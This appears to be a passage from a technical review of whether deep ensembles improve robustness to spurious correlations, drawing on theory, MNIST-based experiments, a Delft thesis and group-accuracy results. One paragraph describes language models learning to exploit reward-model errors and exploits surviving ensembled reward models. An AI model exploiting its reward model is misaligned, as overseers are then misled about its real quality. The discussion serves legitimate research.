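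Take a network that has learned two core features and three spurious ones. The true class always gets two points from the core features. The network is wrong when all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, since that class then leads by three to two. If two of them point to one wrong class and the third to the other, there is a tie, which a little noise in the features settles like a coin toss. The expected accuracy is therefore

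$$1-2\Big(\frac p3\Big)^3-\frac12\cdot 6\Big(\frac p3\Big)^3=1-\frac{5p^3}{27}$$

At $p=0.9$ this is 86.5%. (The main text of the paper prints $1-p^3/9$, which would give 91.9%, but the proof in the appendix and a simulation both support the lower figure.)

Adding the scores of a second network, which has learned two other core features and three other spurious ones, gives the true class four points to start with. A wrong class then needs at least five of the six spurious features to beat it outright, and accuracy rises to 97.3%. The table gives the chance of each outcome at $p=0.9$.

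| | Wrong outright | Tie | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 5.4% | 16.2% | 86.5% |
| Two, with no features in common | 1.0% | 3.4% | 97.3% |
| Two, sharing one core and one spurious feature | 2.4% | 6.0% | 94.6% |
| Two, with the same features | 5.4% | 16.2% | 86.5% |

If two networks share a single spurious feature, this removes much of the gain from ensembling them because the feature counts twice. When the feature points to the wrong class, it adds two points to that class's score.

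This benefit remains with two classes. Each spurious feature then points to the wrong class with probability $p/2$, and the same count gives 90.9% for one network and 96.1% for two. Two wrong networks can no longer average to a right answer, but a network that is right by a wide margin can still outweigh one that is wrong by a narrow margin. This relies on adding scores, as Lin and colleagues do, which is closer to averaging logits than to voting.

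For larger numbers of features they give an approximate formula. Suppose that a network has learned $n_v$ core features and $n_s$ spurious ones. Its accuracy under the shift is an increasing function of

$$t=\frac{(1-p)\,n_s+n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

The numerator is the average lead of the true class over a wrong class. The denominator tracks how much that lead varies as the spurious features change. For two networks of equal size that share $n_{so}$ spurious features, the lead doubles, and the quantity becomes

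$$t_2=\frac{2\,\big[(1-p)\,n_s+n_v\big]}{\sqrt{2n_s+2n_{so}}}=t\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\omega}},\qquad \omega=\frac{n_{so}}{n_s}$$

In this formula, $t$ grows by a factor of 1.41 when the networks have no features in common ($\omega=0$) and does not grow at all when their spurious features are identical ($\omega=1$). Sharing core features does not reduce this gain, because core features never change.

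For $M$ networks in which every pair shares the same fraction $\omega$, the factor is $\sqrt{M/(1+(M-1)\omega)}$, which approaches $1/\sqrt{\omega}$ as $M$ grows. If each pair shares half of its spurious features, even a very large ensemble does no better than two networks that share none.

Adding a weak second network can also reduce accuracy. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the first network has learned 5 core and 20 spurious features. If the second has learned 20 other spurious features and no core ones, $t$ falls from 1.57 to 1.42 at $p=0.9$, and the pair is less accurate than the first network alone.

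### Digits with coloured patches

To test the theory on trained networks, Lin and colleagues made MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images that each contain 32 coloured patches. In training, each patch has its own fixed colour for each of the ten digits, so any patch reveals the label. At test time, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability $p$. They trained pairs of small networks from different starting weights. At $p=0.70$ the two networks scored 71.05% and 71.77% on average over 20 repetitions, and their ensemble scored 78.64%. At $p=0.90$ they scored 26.01% and 26.63%, and the ensemble scored 29.28%.

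The researchers blacked out one patch at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Each network relied on a different subset of patches, and the ensemble used more patches than either network did.

For comparison, they made SingleColorMNIST, in which all 32 patches of an image have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature. The table shows a separate set of runs with up to 16 networks.

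| $p$ | MultiColor, 1 network | MultiColor, 2 | MultiColor, 16 | SingleColor, 1 network | SingleColor, 16 | Using the single colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.66% | 78.88% | 86.76% | 37.40% | 37.35% | 37% |
| 0.80 | 49.33% | 55.96% | 64.85% | 27.90% | 27.82% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 26.74% | 29.89% | 34.47% | 19.32% | 19.24% | 19% |

The last column is the expected accuracy of a rule that uses only the colour. A random colour is correct a tenth of the time, so the rule succeeds with probability $1-0.9p$. The networks trained on the single-colour images match this accuracy almost exactly. They apparently learned nothing useful about the shape of the digits, and their accuracy on images with a misleading colour must be close to zero. Sixteen networks with the same fault did no better than one. This repeats Shah and colleagues' result on different data.

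The gain on the multicoloured images needn't come from shape either. At $p=0.70$, each patch still has the right colour 37% of the time and any particular wrong colour 7% of the time, so a network that used all 32 patches and ignored the digit could do very well. Each member uses some of the patches, and the ensemble comes closer to using them all. At $p=0.90$, the right colour appears 19% of the time and each wrong colour 9%, and a second network adds about half as many percentage points. So the experiment shows that an ensemble can make better use of many partly reliable shortcuts, but it is not evidence that the ensemble learned the core feature.

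### When different shortcuts fail together

The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the ensemble helped on a dataset with many features of similar difficulty but not on one with a single dominant feature. Whether an ensemble helps on a real dataset depends on which of these it resembles.

Counting the spurious features that members use is not enough to decide this, because different features can fail on the same images. In Lin and colleagues' model, features fail independently, so a second network's features are often right when the first network's are wrong. Cues from the same background tend to change together. One Waterbirds member might use the colour of the water and another the texture of the waves, and a scrambling test could show that they depend on different pixels. But putting the bird in a forest removes both cues and supplies two that suggest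 "landbird". The same is true of the single-colour images, where all 32 patches change colour together.

The results of Lin and colleagues concern average accuracy over random shifts, and worst-group accuracy is a harder test. The average lead $(1-p)\,n_s+n_v$ can't be negative, so in this model the true class is always ahead on average, and adding members makes the result more reliable. In a minority group, however, every spurious feature may point to the wrong class at once, which makes the lead $n_v-n_s$. For the network with two core and three spurious features that is −1, and for a pair of such networks it is −2, so averaging reinforces the mistake. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble may still fail in the worst case.

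An ensemble has a better chance when a dataset has two unrelated spurious attributes, such as the background and the camera's colour cast. If some members learn one and some the other, their averaged prediction may be right on images where only one attribute is misleading. But the two attributes would have to be about equally easy to learn, because otherwise every member would use the easier one.

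### Several views of the same object

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li offered an influential explanation of why ensembles help on ordinary test data. They observe that most objects have several recognizable parts, which they call views, such as a car's wheels, headlights and windows. Most photographs of cars show all of these, but some show only one, perhaps because of the angle.

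In their account, a network learns only some of the views of each class. If small differences in the starting weights slightly favour wheels, the network soon classifies most cars correctly by their wheels, and the loss on those images becomes too low to make it learn the headlights. It memorizes the few training cars without visible wheels. At test time it does well on most cars but fails on new ones that show only headlights. A network trained from another seed may learn the headlights instead, and an ensemble of enough networks covers all the views. They proved this for a two-layer network, and Lin and colleagues reproduce some of their images as evidence that real networks with the same architecture and training data learn different features.

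Once a network starts to rely on one feature, less training signal remains for learning the others, which is also how simplicity bias arises. If the features are equally easy to learn, the random seed determines which one a network relies on, but if one is much easier, every network relies on that one.

The multi-view account doesn't directly apply to shortcuts, because wheels and headlights are both core features. A member that has learned only wheels tends to make a low-confidence prediction when a car's wheels aren't visible, so a member that has learned headlights can easily outweigh it. But a member that relies on the background confidently misclassifies a waterbird in a forest, because the forest is a strong cue for the wrong class. Lin and colleagues also point out that the theory covers test data from the same distribution as the training data, and does not explain the gains they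 observed under a distribution shift.

### Which random choices make members differ

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, separated the effects of the starting weights, the data order and the random changes to images (augmentations) by varying some between training runs and holding the others fixed. They used several kinds of image network on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes respectively. They measured how much the runs differed by comparing the networks' accuracy after every pass through the data.

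Changing the data order alone produced about as much variation in the accuracy curves as changing everything, while changing the starting weights or the image augmentations with the order fixed had very little effect. Similar accuracy curves do not prove that the networks learned similar features, however, because two networks can have the same accuracy throughout training and still fail on different images.

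Ko and colleagues compared ensembles whose members differed in one or more of starting weights, data order and augmentations. They measured the accuracy gap between the ten classes on which a single network was most accurate and the ten on which it was least accurate. In most combinations of network and dataset, varying only the data order gave the smallest gap, smaller even than varying all three. One exception was a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, where varying only the augmentations worked best, and the pattern did not always hold for other families of network. On blond men in CelebA (see the section on natural images), varying the starting weights and data order together did as well as varying all three, and sometimes better.

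The ranking probably depends on the learning rate. Ko and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan that at high learning rates, shuffling the data adds more randomness than changing the starting weights, because each step depends heavily on which examples are in the batch. Ko and colleagues used high learning rates in their main experiments, and their results changed when they varied the rate. Starting weights can still matter, because Lin and colleagues described their pairs of networks as differing in initialization, and those pairs picked different patches.

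None of these choices changes which feature is easiest to learn. Reordering the Waterbirds training set still leaves 95% of the birds on matching backgrounds, and flipping an image horizontally doesn't remove the water. Extra randomness can lead networks to rely on different features when those features are similarly easy to learn, but there is little reason to expect it to keep any network from relying on a dominant shortcut.

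### Members that start from the same pretrained network

Most image classifiers today start from pretrained weights. For Waterbirds, these usually come from a network trained on ImageNet, and only the new final layer is random. This removes most of the variation in starting weights. Fine-tuning also tends to use lower learning rates, which would reduce the second source of variation if the finding about data order holds here.

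Research on weight averaging suggests that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point stay similar. According to Lin and colleagues, Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2020 that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the weights of two such networks, which is not true of networks with unrelated starting weights. This makes a large overlap in the features the two networks use more likely, though it does not prove that they use the same ones. In the formula above, the gain shrinks as the overlap grows.

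Pretraining can also help by making a core feature easier to learn. Shah and colleagues mixed the weights of a random network with those of a network that had already learned the hard seven-band features, then trained the mixture on data that also included the easy number. When the trained network contributed up to half of the mixture, the result relied on the easy number alone, as before. When it contributed more, the result kept some use of the bands, but less than at the start. Even the fully trained network, which could already classify the data without the easy number, began to use it.

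ImageNet pretraining presumably gives a network some ability to recognize birds, which would help explain why standard training correctly classifies more than half of the waterbirds on land. But every ensemble member gets the same benefit, so it raises each network's accuracy without giving the members different errors to average out.

Networks with different training histories can differ a great deal. Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and a copy of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. On the five ImageNet variants, CLIP had a mean accuracy of 58.1% and the fine-tuned copy 53.8%, while the weight-averaged network reached 63.0%. On ordinary ImageNet, the weight-averaged network did only slightly better than the better of the two, with 81.7% against 81.3%.

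A substantial part of the gain on the variants came from images that both networks got wrong and the averaged network got right. Some of these could have been luck, so the researchers subtracted the cases where both networks were right and the averaged network was wrong. Those cases were far less common, at about 0.5% of each dataset. Heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction also suggested that the two networks used different features. But one of the networks had never trained on the ImageNet labels, which is a much larger difference than a change of seed. There were also 1,000 classes, so the networks' errors could cancel in many ways.

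*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) makes the more direct comparison, using reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. A language model trained to earn high scores can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, much as a classifier exploits a shortcut. The paper tests ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with different seeds, and ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalized better than those with shared pretraining. Some exploits worked even against the separately pretrained ensembles, because all the members made similar errors. Separate pretraining is also expensive, and a developer who downloads one pretrained network and fine-tunes it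 five times gets the less varied kind of ensemble.

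## A controlled test with backgrounds that reveal the label

If an ensemble helps only when the shortcut and the core feature are about equally easy to learn, making the shortcut steadily harder to learn should reveal a range in which averaging works, with little gain on either side. Hidayat (2026) ran this experiment in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found such a range. At its peak, an ensemble of eight networks was 17 percentage points more accurate than a single network. The gain depended heavily on the training loss, and most of it disappeared with cross-entropy. The work is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology and uses only synthetic images.

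### Digits on reserved photographs

Each image shows a handwritten digit from MNIST as a black silhouette on a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Hidayat reserved a separate set of $N$ photographs for each of the ten digits. Every 7 in the training set therefore appears on a photograph used only for 7s, so the background alone reveals the label.

The photographs were drawn at random, so the backgrounds for 7 might be a frog, a lorry and two ships. No general rule such as "animals mean 7" works, so a network can use the shortcut only by memorizing which photograph goes with which digit. Hidayat doubled $N$ repeatedly from 1 to 64, which raised the number of photographs to memorize from 10 to 640. The core feature, the shape of the digit, stays the same throughout. A network trained on the silhouettes without backgrounds scored about 94%.

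The main experiments used LeNet, a small image network with about 62,000 weights. Hidayat trained it from random starting weights with mean squared error, which compares the network's outputs with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. For each $N$, Hidayat generated five datasets and did four runs on each, 20 in all, training eight ensemble members per run. The ensembles of one, two and four used the first members of the same eight. The 95% intervals come from resampling the datasets and then the runs within each dataset, and they are rough because there are only five datasets per setting.

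### Reshuffled and unseen backgrounds

Accuracy stayed high on new digits with their usual backgrounds. Two further tests broke the link between background and digit.

The reshuffled test uses the training photographs, but Hidayat reassigned the sets to different digits, so a 3 might appear on a background that belonged to 7 in training. This background is familiar to the network and indicates a particular wrong digit. The unseen test uses photographs that are not in the training data. They don't indicate any particular digit, but they are also unfamiliar, so a change in accuracy could come from either the lack of a cue or the unfamiliarity.

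For the reshuffled test, the thesis adds a direct measure of the shortcut, the background-follow rate. It is the share of test images on which the classifier predicts $y_{\text{bg}}$, the digit that the background belonged to in training:

$$\text{BFR}=\Pr\big(\hat y(x)=y_{\text{bg}}\big)$$

For an ensemble, $\hat y$ is the prediction after averaging.

### Where averaging helped

The table gives the results for LeNet trained with mean squared error.

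| Test | $N$ | One network | Eight networks | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% | 4.6 |
| Reshuffled | 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% | 17.1 (8.4 to 26.8) |
| Unseen | 4 | 45.7% | 67.6% | 21.9 (12.0 to 30.8) |

At the smallest values of $N$ on the reshuffled test, the follow rate was close to 100% and ensembling made almost no difference or lowered accuracy slightly. From $N=32$ upwards, a single network already scored above 91%, which left little to gain. The 17.1-point gain at $N=8$ is the largest among seven values of $N$. Picking the largest of several noisy results tends to overstate the effect, but the interval is well above zero.

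Two other theses from the same student project found a similar transition on unseen backgrounds for single networks trained with a different optimizer and cross-entropy loss. *Impact of Dissimilarity Loss on Out of Distribution Generalization* (Cazacu, 2026) reports accuracy barely above guessing at $N=1$ and close to the in-distribution level at $N=32$ and $N=64$. *Masking your problems away* (Nouwens, 2026) reports 15% accuracy at $N=1$ and about 80% at $N=32$. When Nouwens coloured the digits magenta, which is rare in the photographs and so stands out, accuracy nearly reached the in-distribution level by $N=32$. The transition therefore depends on how easy the digit is to see as well as on how hard the backgrounds are to memorize.

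### The chance that a seed gets an image right

The earlier vote calculation explains why averaging can help only when the number of backgrounds is intermediate. When there are few backgrounds to memorize, nearly every seed relies on the background even when it is misleading, so $q$, the chance that a fresh seed classifies such an image correctly, is close to 0. With many backgrounds, nearly every seed relies on the digit, and $q$ is close to 1.

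At $N=8$ the average $q$ was 0.713. If every image had this value and all wrong votes went to the same digit, a vote among eight members, with ties settled at random, would be right 89% of the time. The measured accuracy was 88.4%, but the close match is partly luck, because $q$ surely varies between images. The same calculation fails at $N=4$, where the average $q$ was 0.375. If every image had that value, voting would have lowered accuracy to about 24%, but the ensemble raised it to 42.1%. So $q$ must have been well above one half for some images, or for some of the five datasets, and close to 0 for others.

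Hidayat reports that most of the improvement at $N=8$ came with the second member. Voting can't explain this, because two members that disagree produce a tie, so two votes are no better than one. Averaging probabilities can break the tie in favour of the more confident member, which must usually have been right here.

Hidayat also drew 20 random subsets of two and of four members from each set of eight and compared their accuracies, which varied most at intermediate $N$. Some seeds probably produced networks that relied mainly on the background, and others networks that relied mainly on the digit. If the members had been equally accurate and had only failed on different images, the choice of subset would have mattered little. This fits the multi-view account, in which chance determines which feature a network learns when the features are about equally easy to learn.

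*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) proves the counterpart of the vote calculation for averaged predictions. Under some conditions, adding members eventually helps on an example that a very large ensemble would get right, and hurts on one it would get wrong. The paper illustrates this with a network that tells melanomas from benign growths in photographs of skin, run many times with random units switched off to form an ensemble. Accuracy on the whole test set had no clear trend as the ensemble grew, because it rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on the others. The result also covers the losses at very small $N$. At $N=1$ or $N=2$, a very large ensemble would get almost every image with a misleading background wrong, so ensembling removes the few correct answers that single networks reach by chance.

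### Why unseen backgrounds gave a larger gain at $N=4$

At $N=4$, a single network did 8.2 points better on unseen backgrounds than on reshuffled ones. For eight averaged networks, the difference was 25.5 points, with an interval of 22.6 to 29.0. Averaging therefore helped much more on unseen backgrounds.

A plausible reason is that the members' errors add up when the backgrounds are reshuffled but cancel when the photographs are unseen. A reshuffled background pulls every member that has memorized it towards the same wrong digit. An unseen photograph has no assigned digit, so one member may score it like a background for 2 and another like a background for 9, while the shape of the digit raises the score of the correct class in both. With ten classes, the wrong scores can spread over many digits, as in the earlier example of the brown dog on grass. Hidayat suggests only that a misleading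 cue may be harder to overcome than a missing one, and warns that the two tests are not directly comparable because the unseen photographs change more than the shortcut.

A developer who tested an ensemble only on new backgrounds would overestimate how well it handles misleading backgrounds that are familiar from training. The minority groups in Waterbirds have familiar backgrounds. For example, the forest behind a waterbird resembles many forests in the training set, and nearly all of those appear behind landbirds.

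### Cross-entropy removes most of the gain

Hidayat repeated the reshuffled test with cross-entropy in place of mean squared error. The thesis gives the results as differences between the two losses. At $N=8$, mean squared error was ahead by 33.1 points for one network (interval 25.0 to 40.3) and by 51.1 points for eight (48.7 to 53.9). Subtracting these from the scores above gives the accuracy with cross-entropy:

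| Loss, at $N=8$ | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 38.2% | 37.3% |

With cross-entropy, the ensemble gained nothing in the setting where it had gained most with mean squared error. Its largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points at $N=16$, with an interval of 0.3 to 9.9. Part of the difference is that the transition came at a larger $N$ with cross-entropy. A single network trained with cross-entropy needed $N=16$ to exceed 50%, against $N=8$ with mean squared error, and its score at $N=8$ was about the same as with mean squared error at $N=4$. The ensemble's true peak gain with cross-entropy could lie between 8 and 16 backgrounds, where Hidayat took no measurements. By $N=64$, cross-entropy was better by 2.7 points.

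The thesis does not establish why the losses differ. Both used the same constant learning rate of 1.0, but they produce gradients of different sizes, so a rate that suits one may be too high for the other. The rate can also affect shortcut learning itself, since Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) found in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* that convolutional networks, which include LeNet, learn shortcuts less completely at lower rates. Tuning the rate separately for each loss would show how much of the gap is due to the loss.

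The choice of loss also weakens the claim that the method needs no labels. Hidayat made mean squared error the default because it did much better on the reshuffled test in the middle range. A developer whose only validation data have the usual backgrounds could not make that choice, since accuracy on such data hardly reflects the shortcut. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds has the same problem. A developer following standard practice would start with cross-entropy, and the ensemble would then gain at most about five points in this experiment.

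### Larger networks and excluded runs

Hidayat also trained two Wide ResNets, deeper image networks with 16 and 28 layers, using mean squared error on the reshuffled test.

| Network | Weights | One network at $N=8$ | Smallest $N$ with over 50% | Smallest $N$ with over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 62,000 | 71.3% | 8 | 32 |
| Wide ResNet, 16 layers | 175,000 | 13.0% | 16 | 64 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 369,000 | 26.6% | 16 | 32 |

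The thesis suggests that a larger network can hold a longer "lookup table" of backgrounds, so it keeps using the shortcut at values of $N$ where LeNet no longer does. Cazacu chose LeNet for the same reason. But the 28-layer network has twice as many weights as the 16-layer one and did better at $N=8$, so capacity cannot be the whole explanation. The architectures also differ in other ways, and Hidayat used one training recipe for all of them.

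With that recipe, some Wide ResNet runs never fitted the data properly, and Hidayat excluded every result with less than 90% accuracy on digits with their usual backgrounds. For the 16-layer network, ten runs at two ensemble sizes gave 20 results at each $N$. The filter removed none of these up to $N=8$, 6 at $N=16$, 9 at $N=32$ and 10 at $N=64$. Because 9 is odd, at least one run at $N=32$ kept its result for one ensemble size and lost the other, so the comparison between one and two members is not always between the same runs. For the 28-layer network, the filter removed one result in ten at each $N$ from 8 upwards.

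Among the results that remained, a second 16-layer network added at most 2.5 points (interval −0.8 to 5.9), at $N=16$. At the same $N$, a single 28-layer network beat the pair by 25.4 points (7.4 to 42.5), although it has only slightly more weights (369,000 against 349,000). For the Wide ResNets, one deeper network was therefore far better than two shallower ones of similar total size, a possibility that Abe and colleagues had raised for ensembles in general.

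The LeNet results suggest the opposite. Eight LeNets have about 496,000 weights in total and scored 88.4% at $N=8$, where the 28-layer network scored 26.6%. Which option is better in this experiment depends as much on the kind of network as on whether the weights are in one network or several. The wide interval and unequal exclusions are further reasons not to treat 25.4 points as a typical advantage.

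### What the follow rate measures

At $N=8$, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 88.4% and the background-follow rate fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. Hidayat notes that this rate alone doesn't show whether the members rely less on the background or whether averaging cancels their errors. But every member was trained independently in the same way, and the single network is one of the eight. Training more networks therefore did not make any of them rely less on the background, so the fall comes from averaging alone.

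At least 4.7% of the test images must have kept a background that matched their label. With eight members, the share of predictions that are correct and the share that follow the background sum to 104.7%. If every digit had received another digit's backgrounds, no prediction could do both, and the sum could not exceed 100%.

The Wide ResNet results give a rough upper limit on the share of test images that keep a matching background. These images are like ordinary in-distribution images, on which every retained network scored at least 90%. The 16-layer network's total accuracy was 13.0% at $N=8$, so the share is at most about 14%, assuming that this network's test sets had the same share. A share near 10% would be natural, because a random reassignment of ten sets leaves one of them in place on average. Readers could check how the reassignment works in the code that the thesis links to.

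Matching images raise the lowest follow rate that a good classifier can reach. A network that read every digit perfectly would still "follow" the background on all of them, so with a matching share of $s$ its rate would be $s$, not zero. If the classifier gets all the matching images right, its follow rate on the images with a misleading background is

$$\frac{\text{BFR}-s}{1-s}$$

| Share of matching backgrounds | One network | Eight networks |
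|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 23.3% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| 14% | 15.0% | 2.7% |

Based on the published rates, the ensemble appears to have cut background-following by 39%. On the images where the background misleads, the reduction was larger, at 48% in the top row and 63% in the middle row. Accuracy also needs to be measured on only these images. With a share of 10%, it rose from 68.1% to 87.1% on them, slightly more than the published gain.

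Accuracy rose by 17.1 points while the follow rate fell by 10.6, so following the background less often accounts for only part of the improvement. If the single network and the ensemble both classified the matching images correctly, the remaining 6.5 points came from images on which the single network had predicted neither the true digit nor the background's. Averaging also removes ordinary mistakes like these, though some of them may still have involved the background, since a confusing photograph can cause an error without making the network predict the background's digit.

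### From silhouettes to photographs

In this dataset, the shortcut requires recognizing individual photographs, and the number of photographs controls how hard it is to learn. Natural shortcuts rarely depend on recognizing particular images. A network that has learned to detect water can apply one rule to thousands of lakes and beaches, including ones it has never seen. The Waterbirds shortcut may therefore be closer in difficulty to the small values of $N$, where ensembling did nothing, even though Waterbirds has far more distinct backgrounds than this dataset has at any $N$. The thesis has no experiments on natural images that could settle this.

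The background also predicts the label perfectly in these training images, so there are no minority groups to learn from, whereas 5% of the birds in Waterbirds stand on the wrong background. Such exceptions might push some seeds towards the core feature and widen the range where averaging helps. Large networks might equally memorize the exceptions and keep using the shortcut, as Shah and colleagues observed with a feature that was right 95% of the time.

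The largest ensemble had eight LeNets. The gain had levelled off at $N=8$, so adding more LeNets would probably help little. The Wide ResNet ensembles had at most two members, so it is unclear whether larger ones would have gained more.

Closing several of these gaps would take little compute. Training all 3,710 networks in the thesis took 17.1 hours on a laptop's graphics processor, or about 17 seconds each. *Evaluation of Similarity Loss on Out of Distribution generalization of Neural Networks* (Bakker, 2026), another thesis from the project, describes a generator for the same kind of images with a setting that lets digits share some of their backgrounds. Using this setting would make the correlation partial, so a developer could measure how the ensemble's gain changes as the background predicts the digit less reliably.

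## What ensembling does to minority groups in natural images

On photographs and X-rays, ensembling has mostly raised accuracy on the groups where single networks do worst. Groups where accuracy was already higher often gained more, so the gaps sometimes grew. In the most direct test of a shortcut, which used CelebA, an ensemble of 20 networks more than doubled accuracy on blond men but still misclassified almost four in five of them.

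### Best and worst classes

To find out which classes benefit from a plain ensemble, Ko and colleagues trained 20 networks with the same architecture, data and settings. They ranked the classes of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet by a single network's accuracy, then tracked accuracy on the ten best and ten worst classes as they added members. They tested six architectures on each dataset, and the table shows the results for ResNet-18. Its last column gives disagreement, the share of test images on which two members predict different classes.

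| Dataset | Classes | One network | Twenty networks | Gain in points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | All 100 | 73.57% | 78.15% | 4.58 | |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten best | 92.00% | 94.19% | 2.19 | 7.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten worst | 49.70% | 59.13% | 9.43 | 39.89% |
| TinyImageNet | All 200 | 49.29% | 56.50% | 7.21 | |
| TinyImageNet | Ten best | 84.20% | 86.64% | 2.44 | 9.22% |
| TinyImageNet | Ten worst | 16.60% | 24.82% | 8.22 | 33.21% |

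The worst classes gained three to four times as many points as the best. The best classes had little room to improve, so the average class is a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-100, the worst classes gained twice as much as the average. On TinyImageNet, they gained only one point more than the average, and for five of the six architectures the two gains were within about a point of each other.

Whether ensembling helps the worst classes more than the best depends on the measure. Ko and colleagues mostly plot the ensemble's accuracy divided by the single network's. By that measure, the worst TinyImageNet classes improved by 50% and the best by 3%, but the same gain in accuracy produces a larger ratio in classes that start low. The order reverses when errors are counted: the ensemble removed 10% of the errors in the worst classes and 15% of those in the best. On CIFAR-100, it removed 19% and 27%,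 respectively.

Some of the gain may also come from how they chose the classes. A class can be among a network's ten worst partly because that network happened to do badly on it, and most other networks would then do better. (In an appendix, Ko and colleagues list the classes by the ensembles' accuracy instead, which would bias the comparison the other way, so the size of this effect is unclear.)

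Average accuracy levelled off after four or five members, but accuracy on the worst classes was still improving at 20, and the gains shrank only slowly as the ensembles grew to 50. The earlier vote calculation gives a similar pattern. If 90% of seeds classify an image correctly, a vote among five members is right 99% of the time, so a sixth member adds almost nothing. If only 60% do, the vote is right 68% of the time with five members and 85% with 25. Classes with many borderline images therefore need larger ensembles. Results from an ensemble of five, the size that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended, could understate how much averaging can help a weak group.

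### Disagreement and shared mistakes

The members disagreed far more on the worst classes than on the best, and Ko and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to this difference. Across architectures, the correlation between disagreement and the gain in accuracy was 0.975 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on TinyImageNet. They conclude that single networks' poor results on the worst classes are not systematic, and that ensembling can therefore overcome them.

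The TinyImageNet figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Two members disagree on 33% of the images in the worst classes, so they agree on 67%. A single network is right on only about 17% of these images, so both members can be right on at most about 17%. They must therefore predict the same wrong class on at least about half of the images. Averaging more networks of the same kind will rarely correct these errors. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 10% for shared mistakes, and the worst classes gained more than they did on TinyImageNet.

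These classes are also hard for a different reason than the minority groups in Waterbirds. For most of the CIFAR-100 architectures, the worst classes include boy, girl, man, seal and otter, while the best include wardrobe, orange and motorcycle. Each class has the same number of training images. Networks probably do badly on the worst classes because those classes look alike, and a new seed can easily change whether a network classifies a blurry child as a boy or a girl. In Waterbirds, a forest background pushes every network that has learned the shortcut towards classifying a waterbird as a landbird.

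### Blond men in CelebA

Ko and colleagues came closer to testing a shortcut when they trained 20 ResNet-18 networks to predict hair colour in CelebA. Overall accuracy rose from 92.02% for one network to 94.04% for the ensemble, and accuracy on the rare group, blond men, rose from 9.44% to 21.80%. They describe this group as male in the text and as blond men in their chart, but only the chart's label is consistent with the overall accuracy. Men appear in 42% of the training images, so a network that classified only 9.44% of all men correctly could not exceed 62% overall accuracy on similar data.

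The relative gain in accuracy is large, but the ensemble still misclassified 78% of blond men. It removed 14% of the errors on this group, compared with 25% of errors overall. Because blond men are rare, their improvement contributes only about 0.1 percentage points of the two-point gain in overall accuracy, assuming they are as rare in the test set as in training.

A gain from 9.44% to 21.80% is more than a majority vote could achieve if members averaged 9.44% accuracy on the group, because a two-class vote can at most double that average, to 18.9%. The 9.44% figure seems to come from one base network, and the other members may have been better on average, in which case less of the improvement would be due to ensembling. Averaging probabilities could also have helped, since a few confident correct members can outweigh a larger number of less confident wrong ones.

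The training recipe seems to matter more than the number of networks. In Liu and colleagues' results, a single network with standard training classified 47.2% of blond men correctly, more than twice the accuracy of this ensemble of 20. Differences in pretraining, network size and when training stopped could all contribute to the gap.

Ko and colleagues also tested ensembles on census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. With ten small neural networks, accuracy on American Indian and Eskimo high earners rose from 26.32% to at most 28.85%, with a spread of 4.73 points between runs, so the gain could be noise. With ten decision trees, accuracy on Black high earners did not change.

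### Accuracy and equality in faces and X-rays

Schweighofer and colleagues examined the same question by measuring equality between groups. They trained networks to predict age, gender or race from FairFace, a collection of face photographs, and tested them on FairFace and UTKFace, a similar collection from other sources. They also trained networks to predict whether a patient has any abnormal finding from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. For each test they divided people into two groups by an attribute other than the target, such as gender when predicting age. They trained 1,000 networks in total, with five ten-member ensembles for each combination of the four prediction targets and five architectures.

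They measured three gaps between the two groups, each of which is zero when the classifier treats the groups alike on that measure. The *statistical parity gap* is the difference in how often the classifier predicts the positive class, correctly or not. The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference in the share of actual positives it finds. The *average odds gap* is the mean of the equal opportunity gap and the difference in the share of actual negatives it labels positive.

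On FairFace with age as the target and gender as the group, all three gaps grew as accuracy rose:

| Measure | One network (average) | Ten networks | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.816 | +0.022 |
| Statistical parity gap | 0.173 | 0.194 | +0.022 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.153 | 0.171 | +0.017 |
| Average odds gap | 0.113 | 0.129 | +0.017 |

(Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.001 from the difference between the columns.)

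Ensembling raised accuracy in all twelve face tests, by between 0.009 and 0.022, but the gaps between groups did not always grow. When the networks predicted gender and the groups were younger and older people, the equal opportunity gap fell by 0.007 on FairFace and 0.006 on UTKFace. Significant changes mostly occurred where single networks already had substantial gaps, and the biggest increases were in tests where age was the target. Most of the change came from adding the second network. On the X-rays, ensembling improved predictions only slightly, and the gaps changed little.

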